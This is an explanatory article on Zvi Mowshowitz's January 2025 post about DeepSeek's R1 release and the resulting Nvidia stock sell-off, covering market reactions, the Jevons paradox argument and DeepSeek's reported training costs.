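# Zvi Mowshowitz's "DeepSeek: Panic at the App Store" on the market shock of January 2025

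## What is "DeepSeek: Panic at the App Store", and what was it reacting to?

"DeepSeek: Panic at the App Store" is a long blog post that the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz published on Monday 27 January 2025, while US technology shares were falling. A week earlier the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a capable and very cheap AI model, and over the weekend its free chatbot app had climbed to first place in Apple's US App Store. As investors sold, Nvidia, the leading maker of the chips used to train and run AI models, closed almost 17% down, according to a figure Mowshowitz quoted two days later in *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday*. In the Monday post, he tries to go through everything people had said about DeepSeek since the previous Thursday and to calm people down.

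### The author and his method

Mowshowitz writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, which is now mostly about AI. He used to play the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally and has worked at the trading firm Jane Street. He thinks that AI smarter than people could well kill everyone, and that nobody has a plan with much chance of preventing it.

In his newsletter's blurb, Mowshowitz offers "speed premium short term updates" alongside slower work. The DeepSeek post is one of these updates, and in it he warns that he is writing quickly and will no doubt refine his view of what the news meant for markets.

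Mowshowitz builds posts like this from other people's remarks, mostly from Twitter, and his replies to them. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, had written eight numbered notes to correct errors about DeepSeek, and Mowshowitz reprints all eight. He agrees with the first six but disputes part of the seventh, which concerns o1, a "reasoning model" that the American company OpenAI had trained to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Ball had bet that a Chinese team would reproduce o1 within three months, and he thought DeepSeek's R1 should have surprised nobody. Mowshowitz vouches for the bet and grants that some imitation was inevitable, but he says that what people knew when o1 appeared gave them no good reason to expect one this soon or this good.

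The post quotes other people, whose words can be misattributed to Mowshowitz. The line "Jevons paradox strikes again!" comes from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. The joke that DeepSeek did it all with $47 and a refurbished Chromebook comes from the journalist Kevin Roose, and Mowshowitz repeats it only to say that DeepSeek didn't.

### DeepSeek, V3 and R1

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI laboratory in Hangzhou. It grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that three computer scientists founded in 2016, according to IBM's *DeepSeek*. It is odd for a hedge fund to give away something so valuable, and Mowshowitz considered several possible motives. The founders might be idealists, might want prestige to attract engineers and investors, or might plan to charge later, like everyone else. He also wondered whether the fund could make trades using what people type into the chatbot, and whether the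 Chinese state had asked for the release. DeepSeek stressed the idealism and said it wanted to make open-source AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work) a reality for everyone. Mowshowitz believed that DeepSeek intended to do this, but thought it very uncertain which motive would prevail.

V3, the first of the two models, is a general language model. Willison noticed its files online on 25 December 2024, before any announcement, and pointed out in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base* that it was much larger than anything Meta had released. The next day DeepSeek (2024) gave its size as 671 billion parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. V3 uses only 37 billion of them on any given fragment of text. It has a "mixture of experts" design, which contains many specialised parts and sends each fragment to a few of them, so a very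 large model can run with relatively little computation. DeepSeek published the parameters for anyone to download, which makes V3 an "open-weight" model.

DeepSeek then built R1 on top of V3. Mowshowitz, in *On DeepSeek's r1*, sets out the recipe from the company's technical paper:

1. DeepSeek set problems for the base version of V3 and rewarded it for correct final answers and for marking off its working in the required format. Nobody graded the working itself. Over many rounds the model came to write longer and longer workings, and to go back and reconsider its first approach.
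2. The resulting model, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its working was hard to read and wandered between languages. DeepSeek therefore gave V3 a small set of worked examples to start from, repeated the reward training with a check for consistent language, and added material on ordinary tasks such as creative writing. This produced R1.
3. Finally, DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train six smaller models, a technique called distillation.

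DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 on 20 January, claiming performance "on par with OpenAI-o1", and released the model under a licence that lets anyone use it commercially. It charged developers $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1.

Mowshowitz admired R1 but did not quite accept the claim that it matched o1. In his first post on the model, he rated it "a notch below o1" in quality and further behind o1 Pro, OpenAI's more expensive version. On 27 January he called it "by far the best open model of any kind" and said he was using it for a large share of his own queries. The tests he cites mostly support his view. Kartik Valmeekam ran R1 on PlanBench, a set of planning puzzles, and found it about level with o1-preview, an early release of o1, at one twenty-first of the cost. Jenia Jitsev tested it on another set of reasoning problems and found it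 well behind o1-preview, though clearly ahead of every open rival. R1 also tied with o1 for third place on LM Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, but Mowshowitz gave this result little weight because he thinks the ranking is deeply flawed.

DeepSeek did this work under US export controls. By January 2025, these banned the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China and limited sales of chip-making equipment, according to Scientific American's *Why DeepSeek's AI Model Just Became the Top-Rated App in the U.S.* The ban covered the H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022–2024. To comply with the first version of the rules, Nvidia had designed the H800 for Chinese customers, with slower links between chips. DeepSeek said it trained on H800s. The US later tightened the rules to cover the H800, but Chinese companies kept the ones they had already bought. Nvidia could still sell Chinese companies a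 weaker chip, the H20.

### From the first release to the sell-off

Mowshowitz opens the post by joking that the market did not react when DeepSeek released V3 or then R1, but panicked when DeepSeek released an app of its website. He says this is "exactly the market's level of situational awareness."

The app actually came out before R1. According to the research firm Sensor Tower, cited in Reuters' *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025), the app reached the US store on 10 January. The investor Olivia Moore, whom Mowshowitz quotes, gives 11 January. The app ran on V3 when DeepSeek (2025) advertised it on 15 January. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January and added it to the website and the app for unlimited free use, as Jiang reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

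Mowshowitz knew that the app's release and its sudden popularity were separate events, though his joke combines them. Later in the post, he reminds readers that the app had been out for weeks, so they could infer nothing from it about DeepSeek's business plans.

Other people were confused about when R1 came out. Mowshowitz quotes a commentator, Shakeel, who took the sell-off as proof of an inefficient market because it had not happened when R1 was "actually released last Wednesday". R1 had come out on Monday, 20 January, and Mowshowitz doesn't correct the error. Gizmodo's *Chinese AI DeepSeek Deep-Sixes OpenAI on the App Store, Stocks Tank* put R1's release at the end of December, probably through confusion with V3. The release date matters for judging how slowly investors reacted. US markets were closed for a holiday that Monday, so investors had four full trading days to react to R1 before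 the weekend.

The number of people installing the app grew quickly during those days. On Friday 24 January, Appfigures' *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT* (2025) estimated just over a million downloads, about 60% of them from Apple's store. By Monday morning the total was 2.6 million, according to Economy Middle East's *DeepSeek surpasses ChatGPT as top app in App Store, Google Play*. techcom's *DeepSeek displaces ChatGPT as the App Store's top app* gives the most detailed account of the climb, but it is a garbled copy of a TechCrunch report, so its numbers need some caution. It reports that the app reached first place on Sunday 26 January, up from 31st a couple of days before, and that more than 80% of all its downloads came in the previous seven days. If that share is right, most of the app's users installed it after R1 was released.

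### Why the app reached first place

Mowshowitz lists several reasons for the app's popularity. It was free and had no advertisements. The model was good, and it showed its chain of thought, the written steps it goes through before answering. The panic put DeepSeek in the news, and everyone was discussing this new app that people had not yet downloaded. He adds that open-source enthusiasts were praising it even more loudly than usual, but he leaves open whether that made any difference.

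Of these reasons, R1 itself and the talk about it fit the dates much better than price or Monday's fall in share prices. Price alone cannot explain the timing, because the app had been free and without advertisements from the start, yet spent its first week or more well short of the top of the chart. It reached the top on Sunday, before the fall in share prices, although the excited talk of the preceding days probably helped. In a remark that Mowshowitz reprinted on 29 January, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, suggested that price and quality worked together, because many people had only ever used the weaker free models and DeepSeek gave them their first look at what a reasoning model could do.

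Mowshowitz thought others were underrating R1's visible chain of thought. OpenAI hid o1's, but R1's users could see the model misreading a question, stop it and rephrase. In his earlier post he had said he often found the reasoning more useful than the answer. The investor Garry Tan, quoted in the Monday post, thought seeing the reasoning raised users' trust "by quite a lot". Mowshowitz did not conclude that every company should show its models' reasoning, since competitors can train their own models on it. He pointed out later that week that Google had shown the reasoning of one of its Gemini models some weeks before, and hardly anyone had noticed.

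Mowshowitz also warned against reading too much into a chart position, telling readers to "note how fickle the top listings can be". Earlier in January, another Chinese app, RedNote, had taken first place, and the little-known Lemon8, Flip and Clapper were also on the list. On his own Android phone, DeepSeek was only eleventh, while the shopping app Temu was first and Scoopz, which he had never heard of, was second. The technology writer M.G. Siegler made the same point that day, in a passage reproduced in Daring Fireball's *Linked List* (2025). He wrote that first place did not make DeepSeek the most popular app, and that "your mom probably isn't downloading it." A download chart ranks new installations, so an app that most people already have can fall behind a newcomer.

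Still, the surge was large by the standards of AI products. Moore put it at about 300,000 downloads a day worldwide when the app entered the US top ten. Mowshowitz noted that Claude, the assistant made by the American company Anthropic, had about that many in the entire previous month. He thought that most users would lose almost nothing by switching chatbots, and that people who had never used one seriously would lose even less. This helped DeepSeek win users, and presumably would also make them easy to lose. The company was already struggling to serve them. It restricted new registrations to Chinese phone numbers and blamed a "large-scale malicious attack" for the poor service. Mowshowitz thought this might be true, but that too many people wanting a free product would explain the problem equally well.

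### The argument, and its place in the series

Mowshowitz argued that investors in the sell-off were reacting mostly to mood, since the facts about DeepSeek had been public for days or weeks. He said people were misusing the $5.5 million training figure, which covers the computing for one training run and leaves out most of what DeepSeek had spent. He thought computing power still mattered as much as before, so American companies would keep buying chips and the government had no reason to drop the export controls. He worried most that the United States would panic and race to AGI, abandoning any safety measure that slowed it down or cost money. He was also unhappy with DeepSeek, which intended to give AGI away to everyone and, as far as he could tell, had no plan for making that end well.

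Mowshowitz wrote several posts about DeepSeek in quick succession. *On DeepSeek's r1*, written the week before this one, dealt mainly with how the model worked and how good it was, and barely mentioned the market. *Lemon, It's Wednesday*, which followed on 29 January, begins by repeating the point about the $5.5 million. By then Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had praised R1 and said the company would bring some of its releases forward. Mowshowitz took this to mean that OpenAI would go faster and take fewer precautions.

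Mowshowitz published "DeepSeek: Don't Panic" on Friday 31 January. In it, he discussed OpenAI's complaint that DeepSeek had distilled its models, which he found funny, and an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He agreed with Amodei that export controls should be stronger. But he also read the essay as a call for America to race China to AGI, and he was dismayed to hear it from the head of a company founded to make AI safe.

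## Why did AI stocks fall on 27 January 2025, and were investors wrong?

Investors sold AI shares on 27 January mainly because they feared that cheaper models would need fewer chips. Mowshowitz thought they were wrong and that cheaper AI would raise demand for chips. Nvidia's later sales support him, although investors were more selective that day than he acknowledged.

### The fall and the rebound

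When Mowshowitz wrote the post, Nvidia was down 11%, the Nasdaq index was down 2.5%, and the S&P 500, a broader index of large US companies, was down 1.7%. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Nvidia was down more than 13% by late morning, and NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* (2025) reported that it closed down 17% at $118.58. The Nasdaq closed down 3.1%.

Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value, according to Channels TV (2025). This was more than double the previous one-day record for any company, $279 billion, which Nvidia had set in September 2024. Chip, power and infrastructure companies exposed to AI together lost more than $1 trillion, according to Nukta's *US tech shares recover some losses from steep DeepSeek selloff* (2025).

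On Tuesday Nvidia rose 8.8%, and Hoskins and Edwards, in *US tech stocks steady after DeepSeek AI app shock*, reported that experts thought Monday's selling might have been an over-reaction. Mowshowitz wrote that Nvidia had regained half of its losses, but it had regained about 43%. From Friday's close of $142.62, the shares fell 17% on Monday, or about $24. They gained about $10 on Tuesday to close at $128.86, according to Free Press Journal's *After DeepSeek Fever, Nvidia Shares Bounce Back At Wall Street*. Mowshowitz may have compared the 8.8% rise directly with the 17% fall, but the rise started from a lower price, so Nvidia needed to rise about 20% to undo the fall.

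### Mowshowitz's diagnosis

Mowshowitz's first complaint was that R1 had been out for a week when AI stocks fell. In an efficient market, share prices already reflect everything the public knows, so old news should not move them. He considered one defence of the investors, that the app's popularity was new and nobody could be sure of it until the weekend before. But he told readers to ask what DeepSeek's success meant for each company rather than dwell on the timing.

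Mowshowitz accepted that some shares should have fallen. OpenAI, which had no publicly traded shares, suddenly had a strong direct competitor, and other companies could now enter the market more cheaply. The same was true for Anthropic and xAI, and for Google and Microsoft to the small extent that their value depended on selling AI models. More generally, tougher Chinese competition was bad for various American companies.

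He put the rest down to "the vibes". He thought people had bought Nvidia because of its strong earnings and growth prospects, excitement, fear of missing out, and a slight understanding of how far AI would go. DeepSeek badly damaged the excitement. The fall then led to more selling, because some investors had borrowed money to buy the shares. Suppose someone buys $100 of Nvidia, half of it with borrowed money. A 17% fall leaves her with $83 of shares and the same $50 debt, so she has lost about a third of her own money. If the lender wants more security and she has none, she must sell, whatever she thinks of the company, and her sale pushes the price down further. Mowshowitz also pointed to Bitcoin, which had fallen 5.4% in 24 hours although DeepSeek was no reason to sell it.

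Mowshowitz had his own money on this view. He already owned Nvidia shares and bought more that day.

Two days later he disagreed with Ben Thompson, a technology analyst who was optimistic about the long run but thought the market was still absorbing the shock of R1. Mowshowitz replied that today's price is supposed to include the long run, so anyone who expects a share to fall today and recover next week must believe that the market is inefficient. He readily believed this himself about AI, and quoted the entrepreneur Palmer Luckey, who thought almost none of the people trading AI were real experts on it.

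Some evidence suggests that the news spread slowly. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) tracked posts about DeepSeek in 17 communities on the social network Bluesky. Groups close to AI, such as AI researchers and computer scientists, posted slightly more after R1's release on 20 January, while groups further from the field stayed largely quiet until the 27th. In ten of the eleven groups with enough data, the share of users who had posted about DeepSeek in the past 24 hours peaked 1.3 to 1.6 days after the start of 27 January, so most of this talk took place on Monday and Tuesday.

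This only loosely fits Mowshowitz's picture of investors who noticed late. The researchers inferred that mainstream attention peaked on 27 January from the app rankings, the press coverage and the fall in shares itself, rather than measuring it. The sell-off also gave people something to post about, so the study cannot show that attention caused the selling.

### Would cheaper AI mean fewer chips?

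Investors worried that if DeepSeek could build a good model with much less computing, large technology companies might spend less on chips and data centres. Analysts at the investment firm Cantor, whom NBC DFW quotes, described "fears of peak spending on GPUs", the type of chip Nvidia sells. They thought the fears were badly mistaken and recommended buying Nvidia shares.

Mowshowitz agreed with them because of the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can raise total consumption of it. If the cost of an AI task falls tenfold, total spending rises only if use grows more than tenfold. Suppose people run a million tasks a day at $1 each, and a better method cuts the cost to 10 cents. Daily spending falls from $1 million to $500,000 if they now run five million tasks, stays at $1 million if they run ten million, and rises to $3 million if they run thirty million.

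Mowshowitz expected AI use to grow by more than enough to offset the lower cost of running models. He thought demand would be "off the charts" if the best models became this cheap to run. Companies would also want more chips for research, since whoever had the most computing power could reach the next advance first. Even if AI stopped at R1 for ten years, he thought people would buy enormous numbers of Nvidia chips just to run it.

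He also said the argument would fail if AI soon stopped improving no matter how much computing power companies gave it, and people had only a fixed set of uses for it. Efficiency would then mostly make those uses cheaper. He rejected this view because it leaves no room for AGI and probably underrates what existing models can do. But the argument could also fail in a milder way that he did not discuss. If costs fell tenfold and use grew only fivefold, chip buyers would spend less for a while, even if AI kept improving and people kept finding new uses for it.

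One commenter suggested that models might become efficient enough to run on everyone's laptop. Mowshowitz answered that DeepSeek's model was nowhere near that efficient, and that people who wanted the best results would still need powerful chips. In his next post, he added that using every personal computer for AI would increase the available computing power by only about 10%.

Mowshowitz separately claimed that Nvidia's pricing meant it could sell every chip it made whether or not demand rose. He presumably meant that Nvidia charged less than buyers were willing to pay, so there was always a queue. A modest fall in demand would then shorten the queue without reducing sales. But it could still lower the value of Nvidia's shares, which depends on the company's sales and prices for many years ahead.

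Brian Colello, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, also thought demand exceeded supply. Hansen and Alpert (2025), in *AI Stock Rout*, report that he left his estimate of Nvidia's fair value at $130 a share. That was about $13 below Friday's price and $11 above Monday's, so by his estimate the stock was overpriced before the fall and underpriced after it. Tuesday's rebound brought the price very close to his estimate.

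### Emanuel's essay and the tariff threat

Some people thought something other than R1 had set off the selling, such as "The Short Case for Nvidia Stock", an essay of nearly 12,000 words by Jeffrey Emanuel, a Brooklyn blogger and former investment analyst. Shorting a stock means betting that its price will fall. Emanuel began writing on Friday 24 January and posted the essay that weekend. Hardly anyone read it until the investors Chamath Palihapitiya and Naval Ravikant shared it with their 1.8 million and 2.6 million followers, according to Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*.

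Emanuel looked at what protected Nvidia from competitors. Willison (2025), in *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia*, lists four advantages: good Linux drivers, the industry-standard CUDA software, fast connections between chips, and a cycle in which success funded further investment. If rivals could overcome these, Nvidia might lose sales even while the world bought more AI chips than ever. The Jevons paradox doesn't address this risk, because it concerns total demand for computing, not who supplies it.

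Mowshowitz responded to Emanuel in "DeepSeek: Don't Panic". He found it plausible that people were overestimating how well Nvidia was protected from rivals, and that R1's design pointed to stiffer competition. But he strongly disagreed with Emanuel's further conclusion that the whole industry had been buying far too much computing power.

The timing is consistent with the essay having moved prices, since Monday was the first chance to trade after it spread. But DeepSeek's app reached first place in Apple's App Store the same weekend, so it is hard to say how much the essay mattered. If it did move prices, that partly supports Mowshowitz, because most of the facts in the essay were already public. Still, an investor who could not judge R1 without help might reasonably have waited for someone to explain it.

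The other candidate was tariffs. Late on Monday, after Nvidia's fall, President Trump announced plans for tariffs of up to 100% on chips from Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's chips. Some people suspected that insiders had known about the plan and sold early. The journalist Timothy Lee, in Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock*, had already argued that DeepSeek was a poor explanation, because it had trained its models on Nvidia chips and Wall Street had taken a week to react to R1.

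Mowshowitz was fairly confident that insider trading on the tariff news explained little or none of the fall. Trump had talked about such tariffs before, so prices already partly reflected the risk, and a threat that might well be a bluff could hardly justify a 17% fall. Nvidia's stock also did not move when the news came out, and it rose the next day. This is strong evidence, because once other investors knew about the tariffs, they should have had the same reason to sell as any insiders.

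A reader of the post asked two questions that also count against the tariff explanation. The first was why TSMC had fallen less than many other AI companies, when tariffs should have hurt it most. TSMC fell 12%, according to Understanding AI. The second was why American electricity companies had fallen by 20–28%, when a push to build more at home should have helped them.

### Which shares fell, and which rose

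The fall in electricity shares makes sense if investors expected AI to need less computing. Data centres use a great deal of power, and investors had bid up the companies they thought would supply it. The analyst Matthew Donen explained in Morningstar's *Tech Stocks Slide on Chinese AI Disruption* that if AI became cheaper to run, investors would expect less demand for electricity.

Construction Dive found that the worst losses were among power producers in unregulated markets, such as Vistra, which fell more than 28%. Southern, Duke Energy and American Electric Power, which mostly sell electricity at regulated rates, all rose, according to Hansen and Alpert. Investors seem to have sold the companies that depended most on the AI boom and kept the others.

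Mowshowitz thought these investors had also misunderstood what cheaper AI meant. In "Don't Panic", he discussed people shorting Oklo, a company developing small nuclear reactors. He could not see why AI companies would stop wanting reactors after learning that AI worked better than expected. But Oklo's shares had risen 50% in a month, and he admitted he had not researched whether the price was already too high.

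Mowshowitz's analysis fits Meta, the owner of Facebook, less well, because its shares rose 1.9% that day. Meta wanted to lead in open models, and the post calls DeepSeek's success "obviously potentially bad" for it. He quoted an anonymous claim that Meta's engineers were frantically studying DeepSeek's work and that the company's unreleased Llama 4 model was already behind. He wrote that Meta should fire everyone in its AI department if they were not panicking.

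In "Don't Panic", Mowshowitz explained Meta's rise by saying that investors had never cared whether the company could build good models. They cared about its advertising and how much time people spent on its apps, and cheaper AI would help with both. Meta had planned to give its models away anyway. The explanation is sensible, but he gave it after the event, and in the original post he had treated bad news for Meta's AI department as bad news for the company. He explained Apple's rise of just over 3% in a similar way. Apple needed only to run good models on its phones, not to build the best ones, and it could now use small models trained on R1's outputs.

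These gains make it harder to accept that mood caused most of the sell-off. Investors sold the companies that supplied computing and power and bought some of the companies that used AI, whereas Mowshowitz imagined them deciding that the Chinese were better at technology than they had thought and selling "all the tech". Investors may have been wrong about future demand for chips, and forced selling may have made the losses larger, but they seem to have had a definite idea about which companies would lose.

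### A second Chinese model in 2026

Shares fell again after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones, on 16 July 2026. Taboga (2026) compared the two falls in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. For each, he chose a short period based on market commentary and measured the change in closing prices from the first day to the last.

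| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| US semiconductor index (SOX) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| MiniMax | not available | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | not available | −35.1% |

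The broad indices fell by almost the same amount in the 2025 and 2026 sell-offs. The largest losses in 2025 were among companies that supplied computing, while in 2026 they were at MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers that competed directly with Moonshot.

Taboga thinks the models' prices explain the difference. R1 cost less than a tenth as much to use as its closest American rival, so investors took it as news about how much computing AI would need. Moonshot charged roughly half as much for K3 as OpenAI did for its leading model, but K3 used so many tokens per task that the real saving was smaller. Investors therefore learned that there was one more strong supplier, which was worst for companies that sold similar models and had no other large business.

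This supports the idea that investors in January 2025 were reacting to a particular claim about cost. But Taboga warns that the figures are not estimates of what either release caused. Companies were reporting earnings during both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip companies generally while the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Other news could have made the falls larger or smaller, so the figures do not set an upper limit on the effect. The R1 period also covers only one trading day, from Friday's close to Monday's, while the K3 period covers two.

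Investors do not usually sell AI shares when a new model comes out. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) compared companies whose shares tended to rise with AI use with companies whose shares did not. The first group outperformed the second by 1.7% over the five days around releases by the leading developers, and other releases had weaker effects. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) looked at 47 releases and found hints that American AI shares did worse around open-weight releases than around closed ones, but the results were too noisy for much confidence.

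### What happened to spending on chips

Mowshowitz predicted that American companies would not cut their capital spending and, if anything, would build "now more than ever". Within two days, he quoted the first evidence for this, Morgan Stanley's finding that its industry sources had not changed their plans to buy chips.

Later spending supported his view. Alphabet's capital expenditure rose from about $52 billion in 2024 to about $91 billion in 2025, and Meta's from about $39 billion to about $72 billion. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same months a year later, according to Taboga. Its shares had more than recovered by October 2025, when it became the first company worth $5 trillion.

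Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox in practice. He estimates that weekly use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, grew about 109-fold, from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use. Some of the growth may also come from OpenRouter's own rising popularity.

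It is also hard to say how much of the extra demand came from lower prices. Models became much more capable during those eighteen months, and people began using them for long tasks that require far more tokens. Mowshowitz's forecast was right either way, but demand might have grown strongly even if prices had not fallen.

Nvidia's recovery doesn't prove that investors were wrong to sell, either. A share price reflects how likely investors think different futures are. Suppose Nvidia would be worth $150 a share if the AI boom continued and $50 if it ended. An investor who thinks the boom has a 90% chance of continuing should pay $140. If DeepSeek's success lowers that chance to 70%, she should pay only $120. That could still have been a fair price on the day, even if the boom continues and the shares later reach $150.

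A better test is what investors could have known at the time. They had already had four trading days to react to R1, and analysts at Cantor and Morningstar still expected strong demand for chips. But investors also had reason to worry about competition for Nvidia, as Mowshowitz came to accept. A smaller fall would have been easy to defend, but Nvidia's 17% fall in one day was probably too much.

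## What did it cost DeepSeek to build V3 and R1?

If DeepSeek's numbers are right, the computing for the final training of V3 and R1 together would have cost about $5.9 million to rent. The company had probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars or more on chips, staff and experiments. Much of the confusion in January 2025 came from people comparing the cost of final training with the total budgets of American companies.

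### How DeepSeek reached $5.576 million

DeepSeek published the figure in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), about a month before it released R1. The figure is for V3 alone.

DeepSeek counted in GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one chip working for an hour. V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, and each trillion took 180,000 GPU hours, so the main stage took 2,664,000. DeepSeek then spent 119,000 hours training the model to handle longer documents and 5,000 hours turning it into a usable assistant. It assumed that renting an H800 costs $2 an hour:

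(2,664,000 + 119,000 + 5,000) × $2 = 2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

DeepSeek did not actually pay the estimated rental cost of training V3, because it used its own cluster of 2,048 H800s. The main stage of training took just under two months. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the estimate for the full training run would have been $8.4 million.

DeepSeek disclosed that the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a design to see whether it helps. DeepSeek also improved V3's reasoning at the end of training by using the outputs of an early R1-type model, and the cost table has no entry for building that model.

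### What the figure leaves out

In the second of the eight notes that Mowshowitz reprinted, Dean Ball wrote that $5 million was almost surely DeepSeek's marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more training run, excluding building a cluster or paying staff. Two of his other notes help explain why so many readers misunderstood the figure. DeepSeek had been publishing interesting research for a year, so V3 grew out of a lot of earlier work that newcomers had not seen. Hardly any other leading team published such details, so readers had no comparable American number.

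Two days after the post, Mowshowitz added to Ball's list the cost of assembling the data and of turning V3 into R1. He also pointed out that DeepSeek had carefully built its H800 cluster and software to work together, so the true computing cost of V3 "involves assembling the cluster".

He was right that DeepSeek needed the cluster, but its full purchase price shouldn't be charged to V3. A rental price already includes part of the chips' purchase price, and DeepSeek could reuse the chips for other models. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, put the cost of 50,000 chips of this generation at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, the 2,048 chips would have cost about $41 million.

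The post quotes two estimates of DeepSeek's total spending. The writer Nabeel Qureshi guessed that the company had spent over $1 billion on chips, with running costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars a year and another $50 million or more for the V3 paper's roughly 150 authors. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thought computing alone cost at least hundreds of millions a year, and he put a full year of operations at around $500 million, or possibly more than $1 billion. A few weeks earlier, in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, Lambert had warned readers not to judge the cost of leading models by their last training run.

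These are rough guesses by outsiders. Lambert estimated that much the same group of staff cost at least $10 million a year, while Qureshi estimated at least $50 million. The most detailed estimate came at the end of that week in *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. It put DeepSeek's spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. Elsewhere in the article, SemiAnalysis said only that it was confident the hardware had cost well over $500 million. DeepSeek also shared the chips with its parent, High-Flyer, which used some of them for trading.

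Later evidence from other companies suggests that a large gap between the cost of the final training run and total spending is normal. When the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai prepared to go public, they disclosed their spending on computing for research and development. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, compared this spending with the likely cost of their published models. At both companies, and at a third it had studied earlier, final training runs accounted for less than half of the spending.

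Mowshowitz concluded that DeepSeek probably trained V3 on H800s for about $5.5 million, and that the full cost was orders of magnitude higher. He was impressed both by how cheap the final run was and by DeepSeek's ability to compete on hundreds of millions of dollars a year with companies that spent tens of billions. Lambert's $500 million is about 90 times the published figure, which fits "orders of magnitude" fairly well, although a year's spending pays for work on more than one model.

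### Did DeepSeek lie?

Some people thought DeepSeek had made up its cost figure. Fortune (2025) reported that Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI, had told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s but could not talk about them because of US export controls. Wang called this his "understanding" and offered no evidence. Elon Musk replied "Obviously" to the claim. Neal Khosla, chief executive of the health-care company Curai, went further and called DeepSeek a Chinese state operation to make American AI unprofitable.

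DeepSeek's defenders were just as confident. A commentator who posts as Teortaxes cited an estimate of the computing power V3 needed, said it matched the company's account, and joked that "Whale Will Never Lie To Us" (DeepSeek's logo is a whale). He expected technically informed people to remember those who spread the H100 story as frauds.

Khosla's theory seemed false to Mowshowitz. He also did not believe the claim by Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, that DeepSeek had trained on H100s, though he trusted that Hammond was sincere. But he found it naive to think that any AI company would never lie, and DeepSeek had a strong motive to understate its costs. He also doubted that false claims about AI ruin anyone's reputation. American observers had a strong motive to explain away DeepSeek's success. Given the motives on both sides, he would accept DeepSeek's account unless someone produced better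 evidence against it.

Even if Wang's claim were true, it would not contradict the $5.576 million figure, because a company can own 50,000 chips and train one model on 2,048 of them. The claim seems to have been a garbled version of a more careful estimate by Patel and colleagues. They believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the H800 and the weaker H20. They thought about 10,000 were H800s and about 10,000 were H100s. Amodei had repeated the "50,000 H100's" version in interviews and corrected himself in a footnote.

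Even 10,000 H100s would suggest smuggling, because the US had never allowed their sale to China. Nvidia said DeepSeek's work fully complied with US export controls. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that Nvidia later confirmed delivering the H800s used for R1 before the US banned them.

The cost of the run itself is easier to check. Epoch AI used the standard rule that training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token:

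6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

An H800 can do at most about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ of these operations a second, so over the hours DeepSeek reported, its chips would have worked at about 23% of their maximum speed. That share is unremarkable, but it should look impossibly high if DeepSeek had hidden most of its computing. Epoch thought the reported cost was, if anything, a little high for a model of this design. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to DeepSeek's 2.8 million.

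This shows the account is consistent but cannot prove it true. As Amodei noted, anyone can verify the size of V3, but only DeepSeek knows how many tokens it was trained on. If V3 had been trained on twice as much text as DeepSeek reported, the cost would have roughly doubled, which would still be far below what Wang's supporters had in mind.

### Was V3 cheaper than anyone should have expected?

Amodei accepted DeepSeek's figure and argued that it was no great surprise. He compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which his company, Anthropic, had trained nine to twelve months earlier for "a few $10M's". His argument has three steps:

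1. The cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. A model as good as Sonnet should therefore have cost three to four times less by the time DeepSeek trained V3.
2. V3 was worse than Sonnet by about a factor of two "on the scaling curve", meaning that Anthropic could have matched V3 with about half the computing it spent on Sonnet.
3. Multiplying four by two gives eight, so a model like V3 should have cost about eight times less than Sonnet.

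Eight times $5.6 million is about $45 million, roughly what Amodei said Sonnet cost. If Sonnet cost only $30 million, V3 was about five times cheaper, and DeepSeek was slightly behind the trend.

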